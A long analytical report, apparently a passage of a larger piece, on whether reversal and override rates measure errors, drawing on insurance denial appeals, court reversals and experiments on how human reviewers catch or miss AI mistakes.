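Someone who took the 82% reversal rate as the error rate among all denials would have overestimated it about sixfold. Yet after three months, insurers had reversed only 28 of the 133 wrong denials on appeal, or about a fifth. Both problems arise because patients appealed so few denials and did not choose them at random.

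Appeals seem to have worked well for patients who had been wrongly refused. In the sample, whenever somebody appealed the denial of a request that met the rules, the insurer reversed it. Most of the uncorrected errors therefore persisted because nobody had appealed, at least within the three months. KFF suggests that many patients don't know they can appeal or find the process intimidating, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a denial was right.

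If all 28 corrected errors in the table came from appeals, roughly 37% of appealed denials (28 of 75) were wrong by the auditors' standard, compared with roughly 11% of the rest (105 of 925). Appealed denials would then have been more than three times as likely to be wrong as the others, though most would still have been right.

On the same figures, insurers overturned 33 denials that the auditors would have considered correct, more than half of all reversals. I would not rely heavily on that number, because the sources are thin and differ in coverage. KFF's data cover all insurers for a whole year, while the auditors' cover 15 insurers for a week. The figure of 28 is also based on only a few sampled cases, with a confidence interval from 14 to 57.

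The 13% also depends on the standard used to judge the denials, because some were correct under the insurers' own criteria. In many of these cases, the insurer had applied its own clinical criteria, which are not in Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an X-ray, although under Medicare's rule for CT scans there is no general requirement to try other tests first. The agency that runs Medicare told HHS OIG that insurers may add criteria if they are evidence-based and don't contradict its rules, but HHS OIG could not tell whether the agency would consider each of these denials improper.

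The review method may have pushed the estimate down slightly. When the first physician thought care was unnecessary and did not ask for a discussion, the auditors accepted the denial, so they could miss an error if that physician was wrong. The auditors also relied on whatever records the insurers gave them.

The 13% estimate also cannot be applied to the nursing-facility denials of 2024. It covers all kinds of care in 2019, and HHS OIG made no separate estimate for decisions that involved an algorithm. Insurers reversed about 17% of all nursing-facility denials in 2024, so either those denials were wrong more often than the average denial in 2019, or many of the reversals did not correct errors.

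### Why insurers reverse denials that were not errors

KFF points out that a high reversal rate might mean that the insurer should have approved the original requests, or that those requests lacked documents the doctor supplied later. For example, an insurer that refuses a scan because the file contains no diagnosis, then approves it when the diagnosis arrives, didn't misjudge the original file.

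But new paperwork does not prove that the original request was inadequate. In one case from the 2019 sample, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. Her provider sent more information and appealed, and she got approval five weeks after the original request. The auditors' physicians found that the first request had contained enough to justify the scan. In another case, an insurer refused a Botox treatment for incontinence because it wanted records it already had of the patient's earlier use of the drug. If an appeals log listed "new documents received" as the reason for reversing denials like these, the denials would look sound.

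Partial reversals also make the count harder to interpret. If an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, KFF counts that as a denial. If the insurer then approves two more on appeal, that counts as an overturned denial, just as it would if the insurer had refused all 14 and then approved them all.

Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. In 2022 the government's own Medicare programme overturned 28.7% of appealed prior authorisation denials, compared with 83.2% in Medicare Advantage. This doesn't show that the government's denials were more accurate, because its programme requires prior authorisation for only a few services, several of which it selected because of past overuse, and different people decide appeals in the two programmes. Within the government programme, the rate ranged from 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services to 63.9% for medical equipment and supplies,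 and patients appealed only 1.5% of the equipment denials.

### Mistakes that nobody appeals

All of these figures concern denials. Insurers also make mistakes when they approve requests, for example by paying for a scan that the patient doesn't need. The patient and the doctor both got what they asked for, so neither has a reason to appeal. Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, that would be about 487,000 errors, more than the number of denials insurers overturned on appeal that year.

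HHS OIG drew its random sample only from denials, so it also can't show how many approvals were wrong. In 2019 insurers denied 5.7% of requests, so a 13.3% error rate among denials means they wrongly denied about 0.8% of all requests. The error rate for all decisions could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every approval was right, to 95%, if every approval was wrong. Narrowing that range requires checking some approvals.

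This one-sidedness also distorts comparisons between insurers. An insurer that approved every request would have no denials to reverse, however much unnecessary care it paid for. A stricter insurer might make fewer mistakes overall and still have more reversals.

Some wrongful denials go uncontested because nobody has noticed the fault that caused them. The auditors also sampled denials of payment for care that patients had already received. In one of these, an insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be out of network. The insurer found the fault only after HHS OIG asked for the file, and reported that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

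### Baseball, where every decision has a known answer

Baseball's challenge system avoids some of these difficulties. A batter can challenge a strike, and a pitcher or catcher can challenge a ball, so someone has a reason to object to either kind of error. The tracking system also measures pitches that nobody challenges, which lets the league count all the wrong calls instead of inferring them from challenges.

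Challenged calls are still far from a random sample. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails, so players have a reason to save them for calls that matter or that they feel sure about. Yet 54% of challenges succeeded early in the 2026 season, so players were wrong almost half the time despite having a close view of the pitch and a challenge to lose.

Suppose, for illustration, that umpires got 6% of all calls wrong. The success rate of challenges would be nine times the error rate, and successful challenges, at about 1.4% of all calls, would have corrected less than a quarter of the wrong ones. The 2019 insurance denials follow much the same pattern, although baseball players know they can appeal and get an answer within seconds.

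### Error rates for automated content moderation

Online platforms remove very large numbers of posts automatically. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by EU language. The article does not specify a formula, so each platform chooses whether to base its published error rate on appeals.

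The reversal rate can change greatly depending on whether reversals are divided by all decisions or only by those appealed. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. Dividing restored posts by all removals gives 2%, which the platform could present as 98% accuracy. Dividing them by appeals gives 40%. Reading the 2% as an error rate assumes that every unappealed removal was correct, while reading the Lokken plaintiffs' 90% that way assumes that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. A platform could avoid both assumptions by having people re-examine a random sample of removals.

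Platform appeals are less one-sided than insurance appeals, at least in principle. Under Article 20 of the Act, a person who reported a post can complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so wrongly keeping a post can lead to a reversal, as can wrongly removing one. But this requires someone to have reported the post. If an automated filter misses a fraudulent advert and the people who see it believe it, nobody reports it and there is no decision to appeal.

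## Do judges' reversal rates measure how well they decide?

People used reversal rates to evaluate courts long before they used them to evaluate AI systems. Most of the research concerns US federal courts. A district judge tries the case, the losing side can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals (called circuits), and the Supreme Court picks a small number of cases to review. Lawyers, journalists and politicians have argued for decades about whether a high reversal rate is a sign of bad judging.

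### The case for counting reversals

Supporters of the measure argue that higher courts exist partly to correct lower ones, that appellate judges are experts in the law, and that anyone can count the results. Daily, who heads legal data science at the research company Skopos Labs, argues that a reversal means the lower judge made an error "in some sense", and that correcting it delayed the case and cost money. He collected 252,703 appeal outcomes for 877 district judges and found that reversal rates rose with the judges' age. He also calls the rate an imperfect proxy for quality. A district judge may correctly apply a precedent that a higher court then overturns, and a partial reversal may change only the damages.

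Two litigators, Summers and Newman (2012), defend the measure on different grounds in *The "full" method of measuring the Court's review of decisions*. They argue that a court of appeals should interpret the law as the Supreme Court would, so a reversal shows that the lower court mispredicted the Supreme Court's view. They accept that when the Supreme Court has not ruled on a question, a court of appeals should work out its own best answer, and that a range of answers may help the justices. But they think a court of appeals that also predicts the result helps even more.

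In April 2023 the *Denver Gazette* also argued for counting reversals, criticising Colorado's official reviews of judges under a headline saying that they miss a "key test of judges' legal knowledge". The Colorado Judicial Institute (2023), a nonprofit that supports the state's courts, replied that raw reversal counts are misleading. For example, litigants may appeal criminal and complex civil rulings more often than traffic rulings, and trial judges work alone and quickly while appeals judges work in teams with more time. It wanted reviewers to consider appeals alongside reports from lawyers, jurors and parties.

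The strongest scholarly use of reversal rates compares judges whose rulings go to the same reviewers. Vakilifathi and Kousser (2020) did this in *Does Judicial Selection Affect Judicial Performance?* for Arizona, where trial judges are chosen in three ways. In large counties, judges are chosen by merit selection, in which a commission screens candidates and the governor picks from its shortlist. In small counties, judges are elected, but the governor can appoint anyone qualified if a seat becomes vacant before the term ends. The same pool of state appeals judges reviews rulings from all three groups.

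Vakilifathi and Kousser gathered 2,919 appeals from the decisions of 176 judges. Appeals judges fully upheld 87.3% of decisions by elected judges, 88.3% of those by judges the governor appointed freely and 80.7% of those by merit-selected judges. After adjusting for the type of case, the year and the judges' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that an elected judge's decision was 4.6 percentage points more likely to be upheld than a merit-selected judge's. The gap between the governor's free appointees and the merit-selected judges was no longer statistically significant.

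Vakilifathi and Kousser could not find out how many decisions each judge had made, so they divided reversals by appeals. They suggest that city lawyers probably bring more weak appeals, which would lower the reversal rates of merit-selected judges and make the result more convincing. But well-funded city lawyers may also find real errors that a rural litigant would let go, which would raise those judges' rates. Suppose a city judge and a rural judge each make 1,000 rulings, 50 of them wrong, and the appeals court always gets the answer right. If city litigants appeal 20 wrong rulings and 80 right ones, the city judge's reversal rate is 20%. If rural litigants appeal 5 wrong rulings and 45 right ones, the rural judge's rate is 10%.

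Even the number of reversals depends on how each source classifies outcomes. When a higher court reverses a decision in part, Daily counts it as reversed, U.S. Courts counts it as affirmed in the federal judiciary's statistics, and Vakilifathi and Kousser put it in a separate category. Vakilifathi and Kousser also count dismissed appeals as affirmed. According to *Supreme Court Reversals* (2008), some studies leave out vacated decisions, which the higher court cancelled, usually sending the case back.

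### The Ninth Circuit

The best-known dispute over reversal rates concerns the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states and hears more appeals than any other circuit. In February 2017, after the court ruled against him, President Trump said he had heard that the Supreme Court overturned its decisions 80% of the time, though he found the number hard to believe.

The figure was roughly right for the cases that the Supreme Court reviewed. From 1999 to 2008, the Court reviewed 175 Ninth Circuit decisions and overturned 80% of them, according to freerangestats.info's *Success rates of appeals to the Supreme Court by Circuit* (2017), which reanalyses counts by Roy Hofer. But the Ninth Circuit decided 114,199 cases in that period, so the Supreme Court overturned only about 0.12% of its decisions.

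The Supreme Court hears few cases, and the justices don't pick them at random. Litigants filed 3,856 cases in its 2024–25 term, and it decided 68 after hearing argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). Over a similar period, the 12 regional circuits decided 24,318 appeals on their merits. The Supreme Court's rules list reasons for taking a case, such as a disagreement between circuits or a ruling that conflicts with its precedents. When two circuits read the same law in opposite ways, at least one must be wrong, and apparent conflicts often make up around 70% of the Court's docket.

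The Supreme Court overturns most of the decisions it reviews, whichever circuit they come from. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the overall rate at 71.4% since 2007. Among the circuits, the rate ranges from 63.2% for the Seventh to 79.4% for the Ninth.

The ranking of circuits by reversal rate changes with the denominator. The table combines 2024–25 results from *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025) with U.S. Courts data on the number of appeals each circuit closed in the year to September 2024.

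| Circuit | Decisions the Supreme Court reviewed | Reversed | Reversal rate | Reversals per 10,000 appeals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 5 | 5 | 100% | 28 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 100% | 22 |
| Fifth | 13 | 10 | 77% | 18 |
| First | 2 | 2 | 100% | 18 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 60% | 9 |
| Ninth | 4 | 4 | 100% | 5 |

The Ninth Circuit ties for the highest reversal rate but ranks seventh among the 11 numbered circuits in reversals per appeal. The Fifth Circuit has a lower reversal rate than the Ninth but more than three times as many reversals per appeal.

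Reversal rates for a single term are also based on very few cases. If each of the four Ninth Circuit decisions had the average 71% chance of reversal, the Supreme Court would reverse all four about a quarter of the time. Truscott and Feldman count one ruling, *Trump v. CASA*, as three reversals, one each for the First, Fourth and Ninth Circuits.

Critics of the Ninth Circuit have a better argument when they use a longer record. In *A Decade of Reversal*, O'Scannlain (2012), himself a Ninth Circuit judge, calls the court's record "strikingly poor". Over ten terms from 2000, the Supreme Court reviewed 182 of its decisions and reversed or vacated 148 of them, or 81%, compared with 71% for the other circuits combined. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But at a 71% rate, about 129 decisions would have been reversed or vacated, so the excess is about 19 cases in ten years, from a court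 that decides more than 10,000 cases a year by Hofer's figures.

O'Scannlain's other evidence is stronger than the reversal rate. In 72 of the 148 cases, no justice agreed with the Ninth Circuit, and only 21 of the reversals were 5–4 votes along the usual conservative and liberal lines. These figures make it hard to attribute the whole record to ideology. He also notes that the Ninth Circuit decided about a fifth of federal appeals but supplied about 30% of the circuit cases the Supreme Court agreed to hear. That could mean that its judges made more mistakes, or that the West produces more of the disputes the justices want to settle.

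By contrast, the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky says in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Supreme Court again rejects most decisions by the U.S. 9th Circuit* that reversal rates "have no meaning whatsoever", because a reversal shows only that the Supreme Court had the last word. His argument seems too strong for the unanimous cases, unless all nine justices made the same mistake. It is more persuasive for 5–4 decisions, where replacing one justice could have changed the result.

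Summers and Newman try to reduce the selection problem by counting more decisions. When the Supreme Court settles a disagreement between circuits, they score every circuit that had taken a side, including those whose cases the justices did not review. They also score each circuit on whether the justices accepted its reasoning, so a circuit that reached the right result for the wrong reason counts as reversed. For the seven terms they studied, their method increases the number of decisions from 457 to 1,219.

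The rankings change when the count includes lower-court decisions that the Supreme Court did not review directly but whose legal questions it settled in other cases. In the 2011–12 term, the Seventh Circuit's reversal rate was 66.7% by the usual count but 33.3% by the fuller one. The overall rate for the previous six terms falls from 73.1% to 56.4%. If both counts treated the directly reviewed decisions the same way, the justices rejected only about 47% of the added ones, which would suggest that they tend to take the cases they expect to reverse. The fuller count still leaves out every legal question that never reached the Supreme Court.

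A falling reversal rate may also show that lower judges have learned what their reviewers want. The Supreme Court found fault with the circuits less often in its 2025–26 term, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* think circuit judges are becoming better attuned to its conservative majority. Summers and Newman would count that as an improvement, because the circuits would be predicting the justices more accurately, but someone who thinks the majority is wrong about the law would disagree.

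### Why the clearest errors may never reach an appeal

The justices choose the cases they review, but in most courts the parties decide which disputes go forward. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, sets out the standard theory of how parties make that choice. The paper is about trials, and later scholars applied the same reasoning to appeals.

The theory begins with two sides deciding whether to settle. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, and the defendant thinks she has an 88% chance. She expects to gain $80,000 from a trial after costs, and he expects to lose $98,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial, so they settle.

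In a less certain case, she might put her chance at 65% while he puts it at 40%. She won't accept less than $55,000 and he won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. In general, the two sides go to trial when:

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of a trial / amount at stake

Here the extra cost is $20,000 for the two sides together, so they go to trial if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

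Disagreements that large are most likely in close cases. Each side estimates the strength of the plaintiff's case with some error, and the court rules for the plaintiff if its actual strength is above a threshold. Small errors can lead both sides to expect victory when the case is close to the threshold, but not when it is far from it. Tried cases therefore cluster around the threshold, and if the errors are small, plaintiffs win about half of them.

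This result doesn't depend on how strong most claims are. If 90% of plaintiffs deserved to win, most of them would settle for nearly the full amount, and plaintiffs would still win about half of the trials.

Summers and Newman explain how this applies to appeals. Suppose a trial judge gives the jury plainly wrong instructions on an important point of law. Both sides know an appeals court would probably reverse, so they settle for an amount that reflects this. The right to appeal has protected the losing party, but the judge's record includes no reversal. If all parties behaved this way, a careless judge and a careful one could both have reversal rates near 50%.

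The reversal rate in federal appeals is far below 50%. In the year to September 2025, the regional circuits reversed 7.9% of the decisions they reviewed on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. The rate was 4.7% for private prisoners' petitions and 11.5% for other private civil cases, where settlement is easiest.

Several of the theory's assumptions fail for these appeals. A convicted defendant usually can't pay the prosecution to drop a case, and someone facing years in prison may appeal even with little hope. The two sides may also have unequal stakes, which Priest and Klein discuss. To avoid a damaging precedent, a company that faces hundreds of similar claims may settle the ones it expects to lose and fight only the ones it expects to win. The sides may also have different information, and some people badly misjudge their chances.

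The assumptions also fail for insurance appeals, but in a way that can raise the reversal rate. Patients and insurers rarely negotiate over a denial, and appealing costs little compared with the care at stake, so clear errors can still be appealed and counted. An insurer that backs down as soon as a patient appeals is doing much the same as a defendant who settles, but its decision is counted as a reversal. This may be one reason Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 81% of appealed denials in 2024, while federal appeals courts reverse fewer than one decision in ten.

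The 50% prediction is therefore a poor guide to actual reversal rates, but Priest and Klein are right that the rate depends on which disputes people pursue. Summers and Newman accept this and argue that comparisons between circuits remain informative unless someone can show that their mixes of cases differ. But the burden should be on those making the comparison to show that the mixes are similar, because if parties settle the cases with clear errors, a circuit with many such errors could have the same reversal rate as a circuit with few.

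Circuits hear different mixes of cases, so the trial judges and agencies below two circuits can look equally accurate overall even when their reversal rates differ for each type of case. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits each reversed 7.2% of the decisions they reviewed in the year to September 2025, but the Fifth reversed 3.3% of criminal decisions and the Ninth 7.8%. In private civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the Fifth reversed 15.2% and the Ninth 12.9%. Criminal appeals made up nearly half of the Fifth Circuit's merits decisions and only 12% of the Ninth's, and these differences happened to cancel out in the overall rates.

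Unusual events can distort the figures too. The circuit for Washington, D.C. reversed 153 of the 176 criminal decisions it reviewed that year, or 87%. The likely cause is President Trump's pardon of the Capitol rioters in January 2025, after which the court threw out convictions that were still on appeal. Without that circuit, the national reversal rate for criminal cases falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

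### One mistake, different standards of review

Appeals judges don't simply overturn every ruling they disagree with. Standards of review tell them how much to defer to the trial judge, depending on the kind of ruling:

- Under fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, appeals judges decide the question for themselves. They use it for questions of law, such as what a statute means.
- Under the clear error standard, they overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if they are firmly convinced that it was a mistake.
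- Under the abuse of discretion standard, they overturn a judgement call, such as whether to allow a late witness, only if it falls outside the range of reasonable choices.

Suppose a trial judge finds that a driver ran a red light, and the appeals judges, after reading the transcript, think the light was probably green. Unless they are firmly convinced the finding is wrong, they must let it stand. If the judge instead misreads the traffic statute, they will reverse even if they are no more confident of that mistake.

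Standards of review are rules about how much an appeals court defers to the original judge, and they affect the share of wrong rulings it overturns. For example, an appeals court might hear 1,000 rulings, 200 of them wrong. If it overturns 80% of the wrong rulings and 5% of the right ones on fresh review, its reversal rate is 20%. Under the clear error standard, it might overturn 25% of the wrong rulings and 0.5% of the right ones, which would make the reversal rate 5.4% for the same rulings. A judge who mostly decides questions of fact will therefore tend to have a lower reversal rate than an equally accurate judge who mostly decides questions of law.

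Deference also explains part of the Ninth Circuit's record. Under a 1996 law, a federal court reviewing a state prisoner's conviction can grant relief for a state court's mistake about federal law only if the mistake was "objectively unreasonable". O'Scannlain reports that 6 of the Ninth Circuit's 18 reversals in the 2010–11 term came in such cases. In an earlier case, *Woodford v. Visciotti*, the Supreme Court held that the Ninth Circuit had confused an incorrect decision with an unreasonable one. A circuit can therefore be right that a state court made a mistake and still be reversed for granting relief.

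### Who the reviewers are

A reversal rate also depends on which judges hear the appeal. Federal appeals courts usually assign cases more or less at random to panels of three judges, so over many cases each kind of panel should review similar decisions. If some kinds of panel reverse more often than others, the difference must come from the panels.

*Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025), a Tel Aviv University working paper, studies more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. It classifies judges by the party of the president who nominated them. The effects of party were clearest in published decisions after 2000, where the overall reversal rate was 37%. In those decisions, panels of three Democratic nominees reversed Republican-nominated trial judges about 13 percentage points more often than panels of three Republican nominees did. The gap between the panels was about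 half as large when the trial judge was a Democratic nominee.

All-Democratic panels reversed more often than all-Republican ones, regardless of which party's president had nominated the trial judge. Single-party panels were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge from the other party. Cohen and Dehejia found a similar pattern in cases without an obvious ideological side, which suggests that party loyalty matters as well as legal philosophy. Earlier studies with less data found no effect from whether trial and appeals judges shared a party.

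Reversal rates may also depend on a judge's race. Sen (2014), in *Is Justice Really Blind?*, studied appeals from the decisions of about 1,500 federal district judges between 2000 and 2012. Appeals courts overturned Black judges up to 10 percentage points more often than similar white judges. The gap remained after she controlled for the judges' education, professional and judicial experience, American Bar Association ratings and politics, and for the make-up of the appeals panels. She estimates that Black judges would have had about 2,800 fewer reversals over the period if appeals courts had overturned them at the same rate as white judges.

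Sen considered several explanations for the gap in reversal rates. Litigants might appeal Black judges' decisions more often or in different kinds of cases. Black judges might also be more liberal than white judges appointed by the same president, but the gap was no larger before more conservative panels, and civil rights cases did not account for it. She thinks a mixture of causes is likely, possibly including unconscious bias among appeals judges. Her evidence for bias is indirect, because it is a gap that her other explanations did not account for, and an unmeasured difference between the judges' cases could also cause it.

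Cohen and Dehejia's findings make it more plausible that reversals depend partly on who reviews the ruling. Panels on which most judges belonged to a racial or ethnic minority were 10 percentage points less likely to reverse minority trial judges, even after accounting for party. Weaker rulings by minority judges would not, on their own, obviously explain this difference.

The number of reviewers can also affect the rate. Halberstam's *Trial and Error* examined more than 20,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. Five-judge courts reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. Seven-judge courts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to reverse, and nine-judge courts were another 9 to 10 points more likely. In about 5,000 cases where courts sat in smaller groups, each extra judge added about 2 points to the likelihood of reversal.

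Halberstam argues that the extra reversals indicate worse reviewing. His model assumes that a panel is equally likely to be right whether the lower decision was correct or not. If 80% of the decisions under review are correct and the panel is right 95% of the time, it reverses 23% of them. If the panel is right only 80% of the time, it reverses 32%. Because most of the decisions are correct, lower accuracy adds more wrong reversals than it removes correct ones.

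The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. The extra reversals could instead come from better reviewing that catches more errors, as with the benefits office that retrained its reviewers. Halberstam's data show convincingly that panel size and reversals are correlated, but reversal rates alone can't show whether larger panels are better or worse.

### Ranking judges

If reversal rates measured quality well, they would be an obvious way to choose judges for promotion. In 2004 the law professors Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati proposed a "tournament" in which federal appeals judges would compete for seats on the Supreme Court. Their suggested criteria included how many opinions a judge published and how often other courts cited those opinions.

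The Supreme Court reverses too few decisions for its reversals to be a good measure of how well individual circuit judges decide. The justices decided 59 cases from the circuits in 2024–25, by Truscott and Feldman's count. With three judges on each panel and about 180 active circuit judges, that is roughly one reviewed decision per judge per year. Reversal rates are more practical for district judges, who have many more decisions reviewed.

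Jay Bybee, a Ninth Circuit judge, and Thomas Miles objected to the tournament in 2005. Scott Baker, Adam Feibelman and William Marshall were still looking for a meaningful model of judicial rankings in 2009. The underlying difficulty is deciding what a good judge does before choosing something to count, and it applies equally to reversals. According to Sen, some scholars suggest a high reversal rate can be a sign of creativity or a willingness to take risks.

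Whether elected or appointed judges look better can depend on the measure. In Arizona, elected judges were reversed less often than merit-selected ones. But Vakilifathi and Kousser also describe work by Choi and colleagues in which courts in other states cited appointed judges' opinions more, while elected judges wrote more opinions. In another study, state judges surveyed rated their own courts lower in states that elect most of their judges. These studies cover different courts, so they don't contradict each other, but both supporters and opponents of judicial elections could choose a measure that favors their side.

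### From judges to AI systems

Override and reversal rates for AI systems have many of the same problems as judges' reversal rates. An insurer's reversal rate depends on which denials patients challenge, just as the Ninth Circuit's depends on which cases the Supreme Court takes. Instructions to reviewers can affect the rate in the same way as standards of review. If one bank tells loan officers to override its scoring system only when it is clearly wrong, and another tells them to decide every application afresh, the first bank will probably record fewer overrides even if the two systems are identical.

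The court studies also suggest a check. An organisation can assign AI decisions to reviewers at random, as appeals courts assign cases to panels. If, over enough cases, one reviewer overrides 2% of decisions and another overrides 12%, the difference comes from the reviewers and not from the system. The comparison shows how much the override rate depends on who is reviewing, though not which reviewer is right.

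The reasons for trusting a court's reversal apply less well to overrides of AI decisions. Appeals judges have legal training, read arguments from both sides, often have the lower judge's written reasons, and can discuss the case with colleagues. A nurse who reviews an automated denial may have only a score and a few minutes, with nobody to argue for the patient. If the system gives no reasons, she can't tell whether it reached the right answer for a bad reason, which Summers and Newman would count as an error. An override under those conditions is weaker evidence of a mistake than a court's reversal, which is itself imperfect evidence.

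The usual argument for deference may not apply either. Appeals judges defer to trial judges on facts partly because only the trial judge saw the witnesses. With an AI system, the human reviewer may have met the patient or applicant when the system has not. In other tasks, the system may have processed far more data than any reviewer could read. How much a reviewer should defer depends on whether the reviewer or the system has better information.

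AI errors are also more likely to repeat. A trial judge who misjudges one witness may get the next one right, but software applies the same faulty rule to every similar case. One justified reversal can therefore mean that thousands of other decisions were wrong, but it counts only once in the reversal rate. When the Supreme Court corrects a circuit's reading of a law, every lower federal court must follow the new reading, but an insurer can reverse a single denial without changing the software that produced it.

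## Do human reviewers notice when an AI is wrong?

Human reviewers notice some of an AI system's errors, but in many experiments they miss more than they catch. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people see a mix of right and wrong AI output. Reviewers in these experiments catch about 5% to 75% of the errors, depending on the reviewer, the kind of error and how long the reviewer has been working.

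### Why people miss errors

Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of mistake. They follow wrong output (an error of commission), as when a nurse confirms an unjustified denial because the software recommended it. They also fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission), as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. An override log may not show errors of omission, since the radiologist had no recommendation to reject.

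People check less carefully when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 10% to 5%, and reviewers relax, so their catch rate drops from 60% to 30%. If they never overturn correct decisions, the override rate falls from 6% to 1.5%. This fourfold drop overstates the improvement, because uncaught errors fall only from 4% of decisions to 3.5%.

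People's attention also drifts while an AI works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Some knowingly skipped checking because they had decided the task didn't deserve it. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

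Skipping a check can be sensible because checking takes time. If each check takes five minutes and one output in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who checks every output spends more than eight hours per error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify.

Time pressure has less consistent effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experiments found people rely on automation more when rushed, while others found they rely on it less. In the paper's own experiment, pathologists gave up a right answer after wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 assessments, both with a ten-second countdown and without one. Their resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each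 average comes from only 19 cases.

Disagreeing with the machine can also count against a reviewer, as it did for the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action when the outcome is the same. So even without pressure from managers, a reviewer may expect less blame for letting a wrong decision stand than for overturning a right one.

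Some reviewers err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

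Automation bias leads reviewers to override fewer of an AI's wrong decisions, and algorithm aversion leads them to override more of its correct ones. In a group of reviewers with both biases, these effects can offset each other in the overall override rate.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

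| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give rough estimates of both rates that determine the override rate. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have overridden it, so the false-override rate was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced group. The catch rates were at least 20% and 45%, respectively. They may have been higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

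If the inexperienced radiologists' catch rate was near that minimum, they overrode the AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so their override rate would have been about 20% regardless of how often the AI was wrong.

These numbers don't carry over directly to a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a good product would make fewer errors, which might leave radiologists even less watchful. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

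A smaller experiment avoids that last problem because its readers also worked without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI's marks. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience fully protected readers here but only partly in the mammography experiment, though 30 readings per group is too few to say much about why.

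Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI model and did not plant any errors in its output. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with the model's estimates. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a type of DNA sequencing requires.

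In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38. The AI still reduced the average error in their estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12, because the average includes estimates that moved closer to the truth without crossing the line. For example, an expert who revised an estimate from 60% to 50% when the truth was 45% would be more accurate but still above the line.

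Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right and others where the expert had been wrong from the start, so 7% understates how often experts abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people are inconsistent from one session to the next and no group repeated the task without AI.

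Language model advice comes with fluent reasons, which might make its errors harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

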